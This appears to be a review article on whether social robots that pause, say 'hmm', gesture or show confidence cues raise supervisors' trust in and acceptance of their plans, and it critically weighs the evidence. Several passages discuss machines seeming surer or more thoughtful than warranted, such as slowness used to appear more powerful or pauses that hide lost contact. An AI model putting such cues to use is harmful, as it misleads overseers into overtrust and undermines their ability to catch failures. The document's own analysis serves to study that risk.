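# Social robots that show thoughtfulness or confidence: effects on supervisors' trust and on acceptance of the robot's plans

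## What is claimed about thoughtful and confident robots, and where does the claim come from?

Social robots interact with people through speech, gaze, facial expression and gesture. Designers usually picture them in homes, schools and hospitals, but some researchers have proposed using them in industry too, to talk with a human supervisor on behalf of remote robots.

In a control room, a supervisor approves the plans of robots working offshore, monitors their execution and can take control. The robots walk, drive or fly around an oil platform or a wind farm, inspecting equipment and responding to emergencies. A mediator robot beside the supervisor, a head with a moving face and neck, reports on the offshore robots and proposes what they should do next. If a fire breaks out, it might propose sending a particular vehicle to a particular tower, and the supervisor can accept, refuse or ask for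 something else.

A mediator robot can copy the small signs people give of their state of mind. It can give pondering cues, such as pausing, glancing away or saying "hmm" before it answers, and confidence cues, which suggest how sure it is through its wording, voice, face or posture. The open questions are whether these cues make the supervisor trust the robot more, accept its plans more often and take over at the right moments, and what happens when the robot looks surer than it has reason to be.

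Teams of people already operate several robots remotely, and how they communicate affects how well they do it. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), operators who sat together finished faster than pairs who worked apart, with less mental load and fewer signs of stress. This finding does not establish whether a talking robot could help operators in any of the ways a nearby colleague does.

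### Plans, trust and reliance

Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in Collaborative HRI for Remote Robot Teams*, described this arrangement for the ORCA Hub, a British research project on robots for offshore energy installations. (HRI stands for human-robot interaction.) The supervisor sets a goal, such as inspecting the north tower, and planning software works out which robot does what and when, within limits such as battery life. Besides accepting or rejecting a plan, Hastie and colleagues want the supervisor to be able to choose among alternatives, change one, approve part of it or redefine the goal. If circumstances change and the plan no longer fits, the supervisor can replace it or steer a robot directly, and either counts as a takeover.

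A supervisor's trust in a robot is different from their reliance on it. Lewis, Sycara and Walker (2018), in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, treat trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that a machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the robot's plan or leaving it in control.

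Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but other factors also affect reliance. In some early experiments, operators used automation when they trusted it more than their own skill, so a self-assured supervisor might override even a well-trusted robot. A heavy workload makes people more likely to over-rely on automation. Lewis and colleagues describe a fire-evacuation experiment with a physical robot in a campus building. The robot had already led participants by a roundabout route, and even those who rated it a poor guide followed it when the emergency came. When the same researchers had earlier run similar emergencies in simulation, participants' ratings matched their behaviour.

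More trust is therefore not always better. Overtrust is trust greater than the robot's reliability warrants. Carli and Najjar (2021) describe it in *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics* as giving a device tasks far beyond what it can do. A supervisor who trusts the robot too little overrides sound plans. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how likely the robot is to be right.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 60 of every 100 attempts, and a supervisor has to approve each attempt beforehand. Approving them all lets 40 failures through. If the robot looks equally confident every time, its look doesn't help the supervisor find those 40, and it makes matters worse if it persuades. If the robot looked more confident before most of the successes and less confident before most of the failures, the supervisor could stop some of the bad attempts. Language models, the software behind chatbots, make this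 a practical concern because the same model can control a robot's movements and generate fluent speech about them. Such a robot can say "let me think" as easily before a bad plan as before a good one.

Researchers mostly measure trust by questionnaire. Hastie and colleagues used a 14-item version of the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, a 40-item questionnaire that Schaefer developed in a 2013 dissertation. People state what percentage of the time they expect the robot to do things such as be dependable, malfunction or have errors. According to Lewis and colleagues, Schaefer built the scale from 580 responses and validated it with 21 participants, whose ratings shifted when the robot's reliability changed. People fill in such questionnaires after the task, so their answers don't show when they began to doubt the robot.

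One behavioural measure is acceptance, the share of a robot's proposals that people follow. Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues (2012) measured it in *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation*, using mazes of one-way arrows on the floor. Twelve participants drove a small wheeled robot with a gamepad and walked beside it while its tablet screen showed which way to go. A hidden experimenter sent the directions, but participants believed the robot had worked them out (a Wizard of Oz study). On some runs the advice led to a dead end or a needlessly long route. Participants departed from only 38 of 514 directions, about 7 percent, although the mazes were easy enough to solve unaided. The figure is low partly because the experimenter adjusted the advice to fit once someone had left the route.

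Researchers can also count how often supervisors take over from the robot, but the count is hard to interpret on its own because it includes both takeovers just before a failure and takeovers that interrupt a sound plan. To tell them apart, researchers also need to know what the robot was about to do.

### The claim in the position paper

Hastie and colleagues argue that people trust a robot less when it is out of sight than when it is nearby, and that no supervisor could remember the names of all the drones and underwater vehicles in a large fleet, or bond with them. Communication with some of these machines is intermittent, so when an underwater vehicle does something odd, there may be more than one possible explanation. They propose giving the whole team one face, and chose Furhat, a commercial robot head that can change its expression and move its neck.

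They write that such a robot could help to raise the supervisor's trust by "subtly and naturally indicating thoughtfulness, certainty, confidence", and that it could give cues to take over control. They also write that "thoughtful interaction", for instance when robots ponder plans, can increase the user's confidence and trust, which they present as a finding of previous studies.

Hastie and colleagues want the robot to instil trust, but they also want its face and body to show uncertainty when the situation is unclear. These aims can conflict, because a robot that shows its uncertainty accurately will sometimes lower the supervisor's trust, as it should. They say that whether a system should report only what it is certain of or all the possibilities depends on the domain and on how critical safety is.

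In the discussion at the end of the paper, they make a weaker claim than in their earlier sentence about previous studies. They write that interaction which indicates thoughtfulness, and even remorse after errors, "may help" with trust, but that this still needs investigation, especially where time is short.

The idea also appears outside offshore robotics. Carli and Najjar note that some designers make robots hesitate or act doubtful because these are human habits, and that a robot that "talks to itself" while it works can appear more competent and trustworthy. They also warn about deception and overtrust.

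### The works behind the claim

Hastie and colleagues cite only one work for the sentence about pondering, *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012). Its abstract describes an experiment on drops in a robot's reliability. The abstract does not mention pondering or contain the phrase "thoughtful interaction", which the position paper puts in quotation marks.

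Other papers with authors in common give more detail about the design, and none of them describes a robot that stops to think. Participants operated a real robot through a slalom course, passing gates on the correct side, while also doing secondary tasks. They could let the robot drive itself or switch to a shared mode in which they drove with some protection against collisions. The researchers had programmed the robot to turn the wrong way at set points. After each error, an audio message announced the running total of wrong turns and the penalty. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each run.

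Desai and colleagues found that when the robot's reliability dropped, trust changed, and so did the frequency and timing of switches between modes, which is relevant to takeovers. More surprisingly, in their regression analysis, participants' trust was more strongly associated with their own actions than with the robot's performance.

In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* (2012), Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues used the same data to examine what came before each switch. In the three conditions with reliability drops, participants switched modes 400 times, and only 39 of those switches followed a warning. Among people who switched after a warning, those who had let more warnings pass reported lower trust (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of the run in full autonomy (0.42). A trust questionnaire alone would therefore have given the wrong idea of how much these operators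 used full autonomy. Kaniarasu and colleagues suspect that people who face repeated failures cannot tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settle for the easier way of driving.

The 2012 experiment supports the undisputed claim that people notice when a robot gets worse, but it does not appear to support the claim about pondering. Hastie and colleagues may have had another work in mind. The closest study in this line of research is a 2013 follow-up in which the robot gave its operators feedback as they drove. According to Yanco's summary in *Designing Robots for Humans*, the feedback left trust unchanged but improved the way operators divided control.

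The sentence about thoughtfulness, certainty, confidence and cues to take over ends with two citations. They may support only its closing words, about face-to-face conversation. If they are meant to support the whole sentence, they support some parts better than others.

The older of the two, *Enhancing Human-Computer Interaction with Embodied Conversational Agents* (Foster, 2007), surveys systems with a human-like face or body, most of them on a screen. It includes a pondering cue, a "thinking" expression that a talking head in a bathroom-design program put on while it processed what the customer had said. White and colleagues compared this head with one that moved only its lips. The expressive face made slow responses seem less slow and drew the user's gaze more often, but users remembered less of what they had heard. Foster reports no measure of trust for this experiment.

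The survey's evidence on confidence cues is less encouraging. Marsi and van Rooden made videos of a talking head meant to look certain or uncertain. Viewers mostly read it correctly, but they took the eyebrow movements designed to show uncertainty as signs of certainty. Rehm and André filmed an on-screen agent whose smile masked disgust, and viewers judged it less trustworthy and less certain of what it was saying. When people played a dice game against the agent, however, its deceptive expressions made no difference. With or without them, players caught its lies about 73 percent of the time and wrongly accused it 54 percent of the time. Rehm and André think this was because players were attending to the game. A supervisor dealing with a fire on a platform will be attending to the fire, which is a reason to doubt that ratings of short video clips apply in a control room.

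Two more of Foster's cases are evidence against the idea that more expression brings more trust and that trust brings action. Visitors to a research laboratory who saw a physical robot penguin move only to speak rated it more reliable than did those who saw its full range of gestures. In a month-long trial, an on-screen exercise adviser that made small talk and showed empathy won more trust than a plainer version, but its users did not exercise more. Foster judges embodied agents favourably overall but says designers must test each one to see whether it has the intended effect. No participant in the surveyed experiments was asked to take control of a robot.

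In the other cited study, *Confidence in uncertainty* (Loth, Jettka and colleagues, 2018), sixteen participants each operated a physical bartending robot from another room. They could not see or hear the customers, who were two members of the research team, and had to rely on the output of the robot's sensors and speech recogniser. In half the trials they saw only the recogniser's final estimate of what a customer had said. In the other half they also saw its early estimates, each with a confidence level.

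Loth and colleagues studied when people act on uncertain information and found that it depended on how much harm a mistake would do. Reading out the drinks menu unasked does no harm, and participants did it after only 1.8 guesses on average when early guesses were visible. The robot could not take back a drink it had served, so participants waited for 3.4 guesses on average for a single customer's order. Across all servings, they first checked with a question such as "A coke for you?" 62 of 165 times.

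This is useful to anyone designing a mediator robot. When the robot asks the supervisor a question, it gives a confidence cue, and the answer can prevent the error. But Loth and colleagues studied how people act on a machine's uncertainty. They did not test how a robot's signs of certainty affect a person's trust in it or whether that person takes control. Their paper also gives a reason to be wary of pauses, which work as pondering cues only if the supervisor interprets them that way. Citing earlier work, they warn that slow responses annoy users and that a user may take a pause to mean the machine has not understood.

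Hastie and colleagues cite more direct evidence that human-likeness in general increases trust. In a 2014 experiment by Waytz and colleagues, drivers trusted an autonomous vehicle more when it had human features such as a name and a voice, though neither of these is a sign of thinking or certainty.

### The experiment on control

The position paper also contains a small experiment on a different question, how much control the supervisor should keep. Hastie and colleagues recruited 25 people on their campus and told them that a robot assistant would help them resolve an emergency on an oil rig. They had three minutes before the rig would have to be evacuated. A hidden person operated the assistant, a Furhat head, following a fixed sequence of steps. The distant robots were simulated.

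Every participant did the task twice. With high control, the participant chose which robot to send and where. With low control, the assistant found an available robot and proposed sending it to a given place, and the participant agreed, which is the simplest form of plan approval. Half the participants began with high control and half with low, and all filled in the 14-item Schaefer questionnaire after each round.

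Trust did not differ significantly between high and low control. When Hastie and colleagues split the participants by which version they had met first, one questionnaire item showed a difference. Participants who began with high control gave a median estimate of 20% for how often the robot would have errors, compared with 10% for those who began with low control. The researchers infer that starting with low control leads to higher trust, at least among novices, who can watch what works before they have to choose for themselves. They think experts might prefer to keep control throughout.

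The evidence for this is thin. Testing fourteen independent items separately at the usual 5 percent level gives a roughly even chance of at least one false positive. These items overlap, so the chance would be somewhat smaller if the researchers tested them all this way. The test's rank statistic is 429.5, but the ranks of 25 scores add up to only 325, so the analysis must have used more than one score per person, most likely both questionnaires from everybody. That treats two answers from one participant as if they came from two people, which also makes the result look stronger than it is.

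Neither version of the task varied how thoughtful or confident the robot seemed. The robot's head blinked, and the researchers planned to add head movements and more expressive intonation later. There were long pauses while the participant and the assistant waited for the distant robots to move, but the researchers did not compare them with shorter ones. Hastie and colleagues do not report how many proposals participants refused, so the experiment gives no measure of acceptance to compare with the questionnaire. The experiment also had no version without the robot head. The comparison with a smart speaker came later.

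## Does a robot that visibly stops to think earn more trust?

People tend to see a robot that visibly stops to think as more thoughtful, and sometimes as more likeable or more alive, but it is much less clear that they trust it more. Few experiments on pondering cues measured trust, and most of those used written scenarios or text chatbots rather than robots.

A robot can pause, glance away, say "hmm" or make a small preparatory movement, such as looking at a door handle before reaching for it. It can also describe its thinking in speech or as text on a screen.

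### Movement before an action

A robot planning a path usually stays still and then moves suddenly. Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011), in *Expressing Thought*, report that even robotics researchers have mistaken such robots for idle ones and had near misses with the robots' arms and treads. Takayama and colleagues looked for a remedy in animated film, where a character's eyes or head move first to show the audience that the character is thinking before it acts.

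Dooley, a professional animator at Pixar, made clips of the PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, attempting to open a door, deliver a drink, usher a person into a room and ask someone to plug it in. In the versions with forethought, the robot looked where it was about to turn and made expressive movements just before it acted. At the door, for example, it looked around the handle and scratched its head. It also moved slightly to show engagement and raised its torso a little to show confidence. In the other versions, it made only the movements the task required, much as the real PR2 did at the time.

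The 273 participants came from mailing lists and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each watched four clips of the robot about to act. The robot showed forethought in all four or in none. Participants described what they thought the robot was trying to do, stated how sure they were, and rated it on seven qualities such as competence and safety. They then watched four more clips, in which the robot succeeded twice and failed twice.

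Viewers were surer of their reading of the robot when it showed forethought (5.69 against 5.20 on a 7-point scale), but they were not significantly more likely to be right (p = .37). The scoring was crude, because a description counted as right only if it contained one of two chosen verbs, such as "open" or "enter" for the door. By that measure, viewers read the door clip correctly 84 percent of the time and the ushering clip only 29 percent, and this large difference between scenes could have hidden a small benefit. The pattern is still worrying for a control room, because a supervisor who feels surer about a robot's next move without being right more often is likely to check less.

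Participants also rated the robot as more appealing when it showed forethought (4.83 against 4.27) and more approachable (5.05 against 4.54). Ratings of its competence, intelligence, confidence and safety did not change significantly, even though Dooley had built a sign of confidence into the clips. Takayama and colleagues did not measure trust, and the ratings closest to it, competence and safety, showed no significant effect of forethought.

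The robot's reaction after the task had more effect on how able it seemed. In some clips it rolled away briskly after a success and slumped off slowly after a failure. Viewers who saw these reactions rated it smarter (4.72 against 3.86, averaging competence and intelligence), whether or not it had succeeded. Success raised the same rating from 3.86 to 4.74, so in these clips reacting raised it about as much as succeeding did. This gives some support to Hastie and colleagues' idea that a robot should show remorse after errors. But reacting made the robot seem more able even when it had failed, which is not obviously good for a supervisor. Takayama and colleagues also say in their discussion that reacting made the robot seem more confident, but their results link higher ratings of confidence only to success.

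### Looking away before answering

People often look away while they plan what to say. In *Conversational Gaze Aversion for Virtual Agents*, Andrist, Mutlu and Gleicher (2013) analysed videos of pairs of people talking to find out when speakers and listeners look away, then gave animated characters the same timings. In a laboratory experiment with 24 participants, characters that looked away seemed to be thinking. Participants also disclosed more to them, and looking away helped to regulate whose turn it was to speak.

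A year later the group moved the behaviour to a physical robot in *Conversational Gaze Aversion for Humanlike Robots* (Andrist, Tan and colleagues, 2014). They used NAO, a small humanoid that cannot move its eyes, so it turned its whole head. Their software combined three kinds of head movement: following the person's face, small idle motions that made the robot look alive, and deliberately looking away. The 30 participants thought the robot looked away intentionally and saw it as more thoughtful, and the robot could look away to keep its turn in the conversation.

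The timing of a robot's glances away seems to matter as much as the glances themselves. In Science Update's radio item *Robot Gaze Aversion* (2018), Mutlu said that people don't interrupt the robot while it is looking away. When the robot never looked away, or did so at the wrong moments, people were more likely to interrupt it and found it less thoughtful.

Interruptions are behaviour, so they are better evidence than ratings alone that people respond to the cue. But letting a robot finish its sentence is very different from approving its plan, and Andrist and colleagues do not report an effect on trust. The cue could also be a nuisance in an emergency, when a supervisor may need to interrupt.

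### When a pause looks like thought and when it looks like a fault

A pause with no glance or "hmm" is the simplest pondering cue and the most ambiguous. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, review earlier research in which people interpreted another person's slowness in two ways. In one experiment, two people found wallets full of cash and kept them, and participants judged the one who decided more slowly less dishonest, apparently because hesitating suggested doubt. In another, participants thought more highly of whichever of two paintings had taken the artist 18 hours rather than 4, because time suggested effort. A pause before a robot proposes a plan could likewise mean that it doubts the plan or that it has worked hard on it, and a supervisor ought to respond differently in each case.

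Efendić and colleagues ran seven online studies, none involving a robot, with 1,928 people in total. Participants read how quickly a prediction had come (for instance, "immediately" or "after a long pause") but did not have to wait themselves. In the third study, 486 people imagined that they were sales officers receiving forecasts, and rated how accurate each forecast was likely to be on a 7-point scale. They rated slow forecasts well above quick ones when the forecasts came from a human colleague (4.85 against 3.34), but slightly below quick ones when they came from an algorithm (4.69 against 4.91).

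Participants thought that slow algorithms, like slow people, had put in more effort. The more effort they thought a colleague had made, the more accurate they expected the forecast to be, but an algorithm's perceived effort made no difference to the accuracy they expected. About 81 percent said that forecasting sales was difficult for a person, and about 79 percent said it was easy for an algorithm. Efendić and colleagues speculate that a slow algorithm may seem to have a bug.

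If this explanation is right, slowness should improve people's view of a machine when the task looks hard. Two further studies, with 100 participants each, varied the difficulty by giving the forecaster either nine or ten pieces of information or only one or two. On the difficult task, participants rated slow predictions as more accurate than quick ones when human and algorithmic forecasters were combined. For algorithms overall, speed made no significant difference in either study. These results, and a supplementary study in which participants preferred slow predictions from an algorithm of average expertise, show that the rule in the paper's title has exceptions.

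The last study measured reliance with a little money at stake. Two hundred people saw an algorithm's predictions for twelve English football matches, each with a response time of roughly 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. They chose three predictions as their own and earned 5 pence for each correct one. Of 600 choices, 381 (63.5 percent) went to fast predictions. Americans, who knew the league less well, chose fast predictions more often (67.6 percent) than Britons did (59.3 percent), apparently because they had less other information to judge by.

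Among 236 people who rated a run of twelve football predictions, the gap in ratings between an always-fast and an always-slow algorithm grew from 0.44 points on the first prediction to 0.78 on the last. A short laboratory session may therefore understate how much slowness matters to a supervisor who works with the same robot every day. In another study, people were more willing to drop a slow algorithm's forecast and ask a colleague instead. When they knew nothing about the algorithm's speed, they responded much as they did to a fast one, which suggests that slowness reduced their reliance on the algorithm and speed did little to increase it.

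A social robot falls somewhere between the colleague and the algorithm in these studies, because it has a face and a voice but software does its planning. If the account by Efendić and colleagues carries over, how a supervisor judges a pause depends on how hard they think the question is for the robot. A pause might look like care before the robot chooses which of several vehicles to send to a fire, but it would look like a fault before the robot reads out a battery level.

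Their studies also predate the chatbots that now let users choose between a quick answer and a slower, more careful one. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a text chatbot to help with either writing or advice tasks. Each participant waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for every reply to begin. The researchers set these waits, so they did not reflect how much computing the model had done.

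Participants who waited 2 seconds for the chatbot's replies rated them less thoughtful (5.76 on a 7-point scale) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). The 9-second group also rated the replies more useful than the 2-second group did. But ratings of trust did not differ significantly, and neither did any logged behavior, such as how many requests people made or how often they copied the chatbot's text. This is the most direct evidence on delay, and it suggests that a machine can seem more thoughtful without people trusting it more or using it differently.

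Of the participants who noticed a delay, about 45 percent said it made little or no difference, about 31 percent thought the AI was thinking, and around one in seven suspected a technical problem. They suspected this mostly after the longest waits and on advice tasks, the tasks closest to a supervisor's work. Tan told Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, that a designer who wanted a model to appear more powerful than it is "could just make it slow".

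The 2020 studies by Efendić and colleagues and the 2026 experiment by Tan and colleagues seem to conflict on slow machines, but they differ in several ways. Most participants in the 2020 studies saw fast and slow forecasts side by side, which invites comparison, while everyone in the 2026 experiment experienced only one speed. The tasks also differed, and by 2026 many people had used chatbots that took longer over harder questions.

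Explaining the wait may help. Tan and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which a message such as "Analyzing your request..." raised perceived transparency and trust. They also cite evidence that people lose confidence when a system is unexpectedly faster or slower than usual. Offshore, a mediator robot will sometimes be slow because it is planning and sometimes because it has lost contact with an underwater vehicle. If it looks thoughtful in both cases, it hides the lost contact from the supervisor, who needs to know about it. Loth and colleagues also warn that users may take a pause to mean the machine has not understood.

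### Fillers and gestures that cover a delay

A robot that runs on a language model often takes several seconds to recognise speech, generate a reply and turn it into a voice. Designers can cover the wait with a filler, such as "hmm" or a hand to the chin. The older evidence on physical robots is mixed. *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026) describes a 2016 Wizard of Oz study by Wigdor and colleagues, in which a robot seemed more alive when it said "let me see" than when it stayed silent. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which simple fillers such as "uh" made a robot seem less intelligent and less likeable. Longer fillers, such as "let me think" with a scratch of the chin, seem to avoid this.

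Recent experiments have mostly used animated characters in virtual reality. Maslych and colleagues had 54 people talk to nine characters powered by language models in a shop, a hotel and a museum. The characters took 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds to answer. While they waited, participants saw an attentive but silent character, a loading icon with a sound, or a character that turned its head, touched its chin or the back of its head, and said something like "Hmm, let's see".

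When the characters used no filler, participants rated them as less competent after a 6.5-second delay than after a 1.5-second one, and felt less engaged and more uncomfortable. The "hmm" and gesture made waits of 4 and 6.5 seconds seem shorter. They did not significantly improve ratings of competence at any delay, although 35 of the 54 participants ranked this filler first for future use. Maslych and colleagues write that their results suggest delays affect trust, but they did not ask participants about trust. Their closest question was whether the character was "reliable, competent, and interactive".

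Arora and colleagues tested spoken fillers and gestures separately. In virtual reality, eighteen people chatted in a café with a character who played a childhood friend and took about 2 seconds to reply. While they waited, he did nothing, had a loading spinner over his head, said something like "hmm", or made a gesture such as tapping his fingers on the table. Participants rated him as more alive with gestures (4.22 out of 5) than with fillers (3.44) or the spinner (3.39), and found the gestures less distracting. One participant said that when the character looked as if he was thinking, "it felt polite to wait".

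The silent character scored 3.67 for seeming alive, which was not significantly different from the gesturing character's score. The difference in rated intelligence (3.61 against 4.06) was not significant either, once the researchers had corrected for the number of comparisons. With only 18 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. But it gives no reason to think that saying "hmm" is better than silence during a 2-second wait, perhaps because the software picked the fillers at random and they did not always fit the conversation.

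*Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) describes earlier research in which gestures hid delays better than spoken fillers and made virtual agents seem more natural and competent. It also cites a study by Goble and Edwards in which vocal fillers increased a robot's social presence (the feeling of being with somebody), which is not a measure of trust.

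### Thinking aloud

A robot can also put its thinking into words. Inner speech is psychologists' term for a person's silent conversation with themselves, and some researchers have given robots a version that others can hear. *What robots want?*, a 2021 paper on the subject, describes a kind of inner speech in which people weigh the risks and benefits of a decision or ask themselves whether an action is feasible. A supervisor would probably like to hear this kind of reasoning from a robot before approving its plan.

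Geraci, D'Amico and colleagues (2021), in *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust*, discuss how self-talk could affect trust both by making a robot more transparent and by making it seem more human. In *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* (2023), Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, from the same group at the University of Palermo, describe an experiment they designed with Pepper, a humanoid robot. They compared an experimental group with a control group before and after the interaction, and argued that audible self-talk could increase trust and the robot's perceived intelligence, likeability and safety.

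A robot that talks to itself can gain a supervisor's trust by revealing useful information or by seeming more human. Only the information helps the supervisor judge the plan. For example, if the robot mentions that a vehicle's battery is low, the supervisor can use that to reject a bad plan. Because the robot usually reveals information and seems more human at the same time, it is hard to know where any extra trust comes from. Experiments with text chatbots come closer to separating the two effects.

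Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, came close to testing the effect of merely appearing to think. They asked 234 people to tell a text chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. For some participants, a panel showed a sentence or two of "thinking" for five seconds before the advice appeared. These sentences described the chatbot as aiming either to be supportive or to rely on expert knowledge. A language model wrote them separately from the advice, so they did not show how the chatbot had arrived at its advice.

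Participants who saw the sentences about expertise scored the chatbot higher on a 100-point scale of understanding and trust than those who saw no panel (71.62 against 61.72). Those who saw the supportive sentences gave it 65.36, which was not significantly different from the score with no panel. The claim to expertise therefore apparently helped, not just the sight of a chatbot thinking. However, the scale is a loose measure of trust, since only one of its four questions is about trust and the other three are about understanding. Neither kind of sentence significantly changed how competent the chatbot seemed. Participants without a panel also had a shorter wait, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the words from that of the pause. Some people took the pause as a sign of care, while one was "irritated because it took too long".

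Text that contains a model's actual working could be more useful because readers can look for mistakes in it, though they may miss them. In an experiment reported in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read flawed reasoning from a model. Those who spotted the error trusted the model much less, while those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as people did when the reasoning was sound. Whether readers agreed with the answer influenced their trust most. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) adds that even accurate reasoning can make an error hard to find.

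Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured acceptance directly. They showed high-school graduates eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Of the five groups of 25, one saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw one type of explanation: the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, a separately written case for the answer, or a case for and against the answer.

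| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more of the correct answers and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. Only a one-sided argument for the answer raised acceptance of both. The figures therefore don't show what the paper concludes, that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. But each percentage comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people, and the main results include no significance tests, so differences of a few points mean little.

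Another part of the results better supports the warning about persuasion. Half of the answers on the test were wrong. In 56.5 percent of cases, participants rated the full reasoning as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They accepted the AI's answer in 86.7 percent of those cases, and their judgment was correct in only 55.8 percent. When they did not find the reasoning helpful, they accepted 35.6 percent of the answers and judged 66.7 percent correctly.

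The group that saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers and still accepted more correct ones than the group that saw no explanation. A mediator robot could similarly give its best objection to a plan along with its reasons for proposing it. However, the experiment allowed about 20 minutes for eight problems and some questionnaires, and a supervisor with a fire on the platform may have only seconds to weigh the two sides.

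## How can a robot's movement show how sure it is?

People judge how sure a robot is from the way it moves, even when it has no face or voice. They tend to see a quick, direct reach as confident and a reach with stops and retreats as hesitant. There is much less evidence that these impressions change how much people trust the robot.

A supervisor would mostly watch offshore robots on a screen. A robot arm or a drone can't say that it is unsure, but it can slow down, stop or back away, and the supervisor will interpret that behavior even if nobody designed it as a signal.

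### Timing on a fixed path

Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018), in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, changed only the timing of a movement. In their videos, a robot arm carried a cup from a table to the point where a person would take it. The arm always followed the same path, but it moved quickly or slowly, with or without a pause, and in some versions it sped up or slowed down on the way.

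Zhou and colleagues began by asking 61 people online to describe the robot in their own words. Descriptions such as "careful", "deliberate" and "hesitant" were the most common kind. A deliberate robot and a hesitant one both seem unsure, but only the deliberate one seems competent, so the researchers measured confidence and competence separately from then on.

Forty people then rated four versions of the movement on 7-point scales. A pause made the arm look less confident and less competent. Moving faster made it look more confident but barely changed how competent it looked. Speed affected perceived confidence less than pausing did.

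The versions with a pause took no longer overall than those without, so viewers were responding to the pause itself, not to a later finish. Some said the pause made the arm look as if it was "planning", unsure of something or trying to locate something. The pause therefore made the robot seem to be thinking but also less confident, which is awkward for designers who add pauses to raise trust.

Slowness is not always a sign of doubt, however. Another 40 people watched versions in which the arm changed speed, and they generally found it less confident and competent the more often it did so. But of these versions, they preferred the one in which the arm started fast and slowed towards the end. Several said it was slowing to hand the cup over smoothly.

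Zhou and colleagues also proposed a mathematical account of how viewers reach these judgements. The viewer supposes that the robot starts with an estimate of its surroundings, whose precision is τ₀. A confident robot has a high τ₀. As it moves, the robot keeps making observations, and it sees better when it moves slowly. Its precision at the end is

τ_f = τ₀ + the sum, over each stretch of the path, of time × τ_obs / (1 + r × speed)

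where τ_obs is the precision of what it sees while standing still and r determines how quickly speed spoils the view. The viewer also supposes that the robot wants to finish soon but to be certain by the end, so that it tries to keep this cost low:

cost = k × total time + 1/τ_f

The viewer thinks the robot is more likely to choose a timing with a lower cost (the probability is proportional to e^(−λ × cost)). They can then use Bayes' rule to infer from the timing they see how confident the robot probably was at the start.

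Zhou and colleagues set the starting precision, τ₀, at 1 for a confident robot and 0.5 for an unsure one. If stopping to look adds 0.5 to either robot's precision, the unsure robot's uncertainty, 1/τ, falls from 2 to 1, while the confident robot's falls from 1 to about 0.67. The unsure robot gains three times as much from stopping, so a viewer who sees a robot stop has reason to think it is unsure.

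The model's predictions correlated strongly with the average ratings of eight timings (0.86, compared with an average of 0.3 when the researchers fitted the model to random data). But the researchers chose the values of r, k and λ that best matched those same eight averages, and they did not test the model on new movements. They suggest that a robot could use the model to choose a timing that conveys confidence, but the calculation does not take into account whether the robot is right.

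A pause may also suggest different things depending on when it comes. In Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe's (2025) *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, ten people watched a small robot arm move a board-game piece, both in person and on video. In person, the arm looked more intelligent when it paused for 2 seconds before lifting the piece than when it paused for 0.2 seconds. Perhaps people see a pause as thought when it comes before an action, but as doubt when it comes halfway through carrying a cup. The arm also looked more confident in person when it approached the piece faster, and on video when it lifted the piece faster.

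These results are weak, though. Tashiro and colleagues compared six changes in timing on seven ratings, or 42 comparisons in each setting, and counted differences with p < .1. About four would pass that threshold by chance, and they found five in person and three on video.

### Hesitation copied from people

When two people reach for the same thing, one often hesitates or pulls back. Moon, Parker and colleagues (2011), in *Did you see it hesitate?*, studied what the arm's path conveys in such moments. Moon (2012), in *What should a robot do?*, then extracted the typical acceleration pattern from recordings of people hesitating and applied it to a robot arm.

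People recognised the robot's hesitation in online surveys and when they shared a task with the robot. Moon compared the hesitation with the abrupt way industrial robots usually avoid a collision, and found no significant difference in people's opinion of the robot or in how well the person and the robot worked together.

A later design, described in Moon's *Negotiating with robots* (2017), did better. The robot hesitates in response to what the person is doing, so that the two can settle through movement who goes first. In experiments where person and robot often needed the same thing at once, this negotiation could resolve conflicts faster and significantly improve task results without putting the person at risk. *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* (2021) also reports positive results for this kind of hesitation compared with simply stopping.

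The difference may be that people could respond to the later robot's hesitation by taking their turn or giving way, and the robot would react to what they did. A supervisor who sees a distant robot arm hesitate needs a similar chance to respond, such as time to stop it. But Moon's robots hesitated over whose turn it was, while a supervisor wants to know whether the robot is likely to fail. A robot can be quite sure of its grip while it waits for someone to move their hand.

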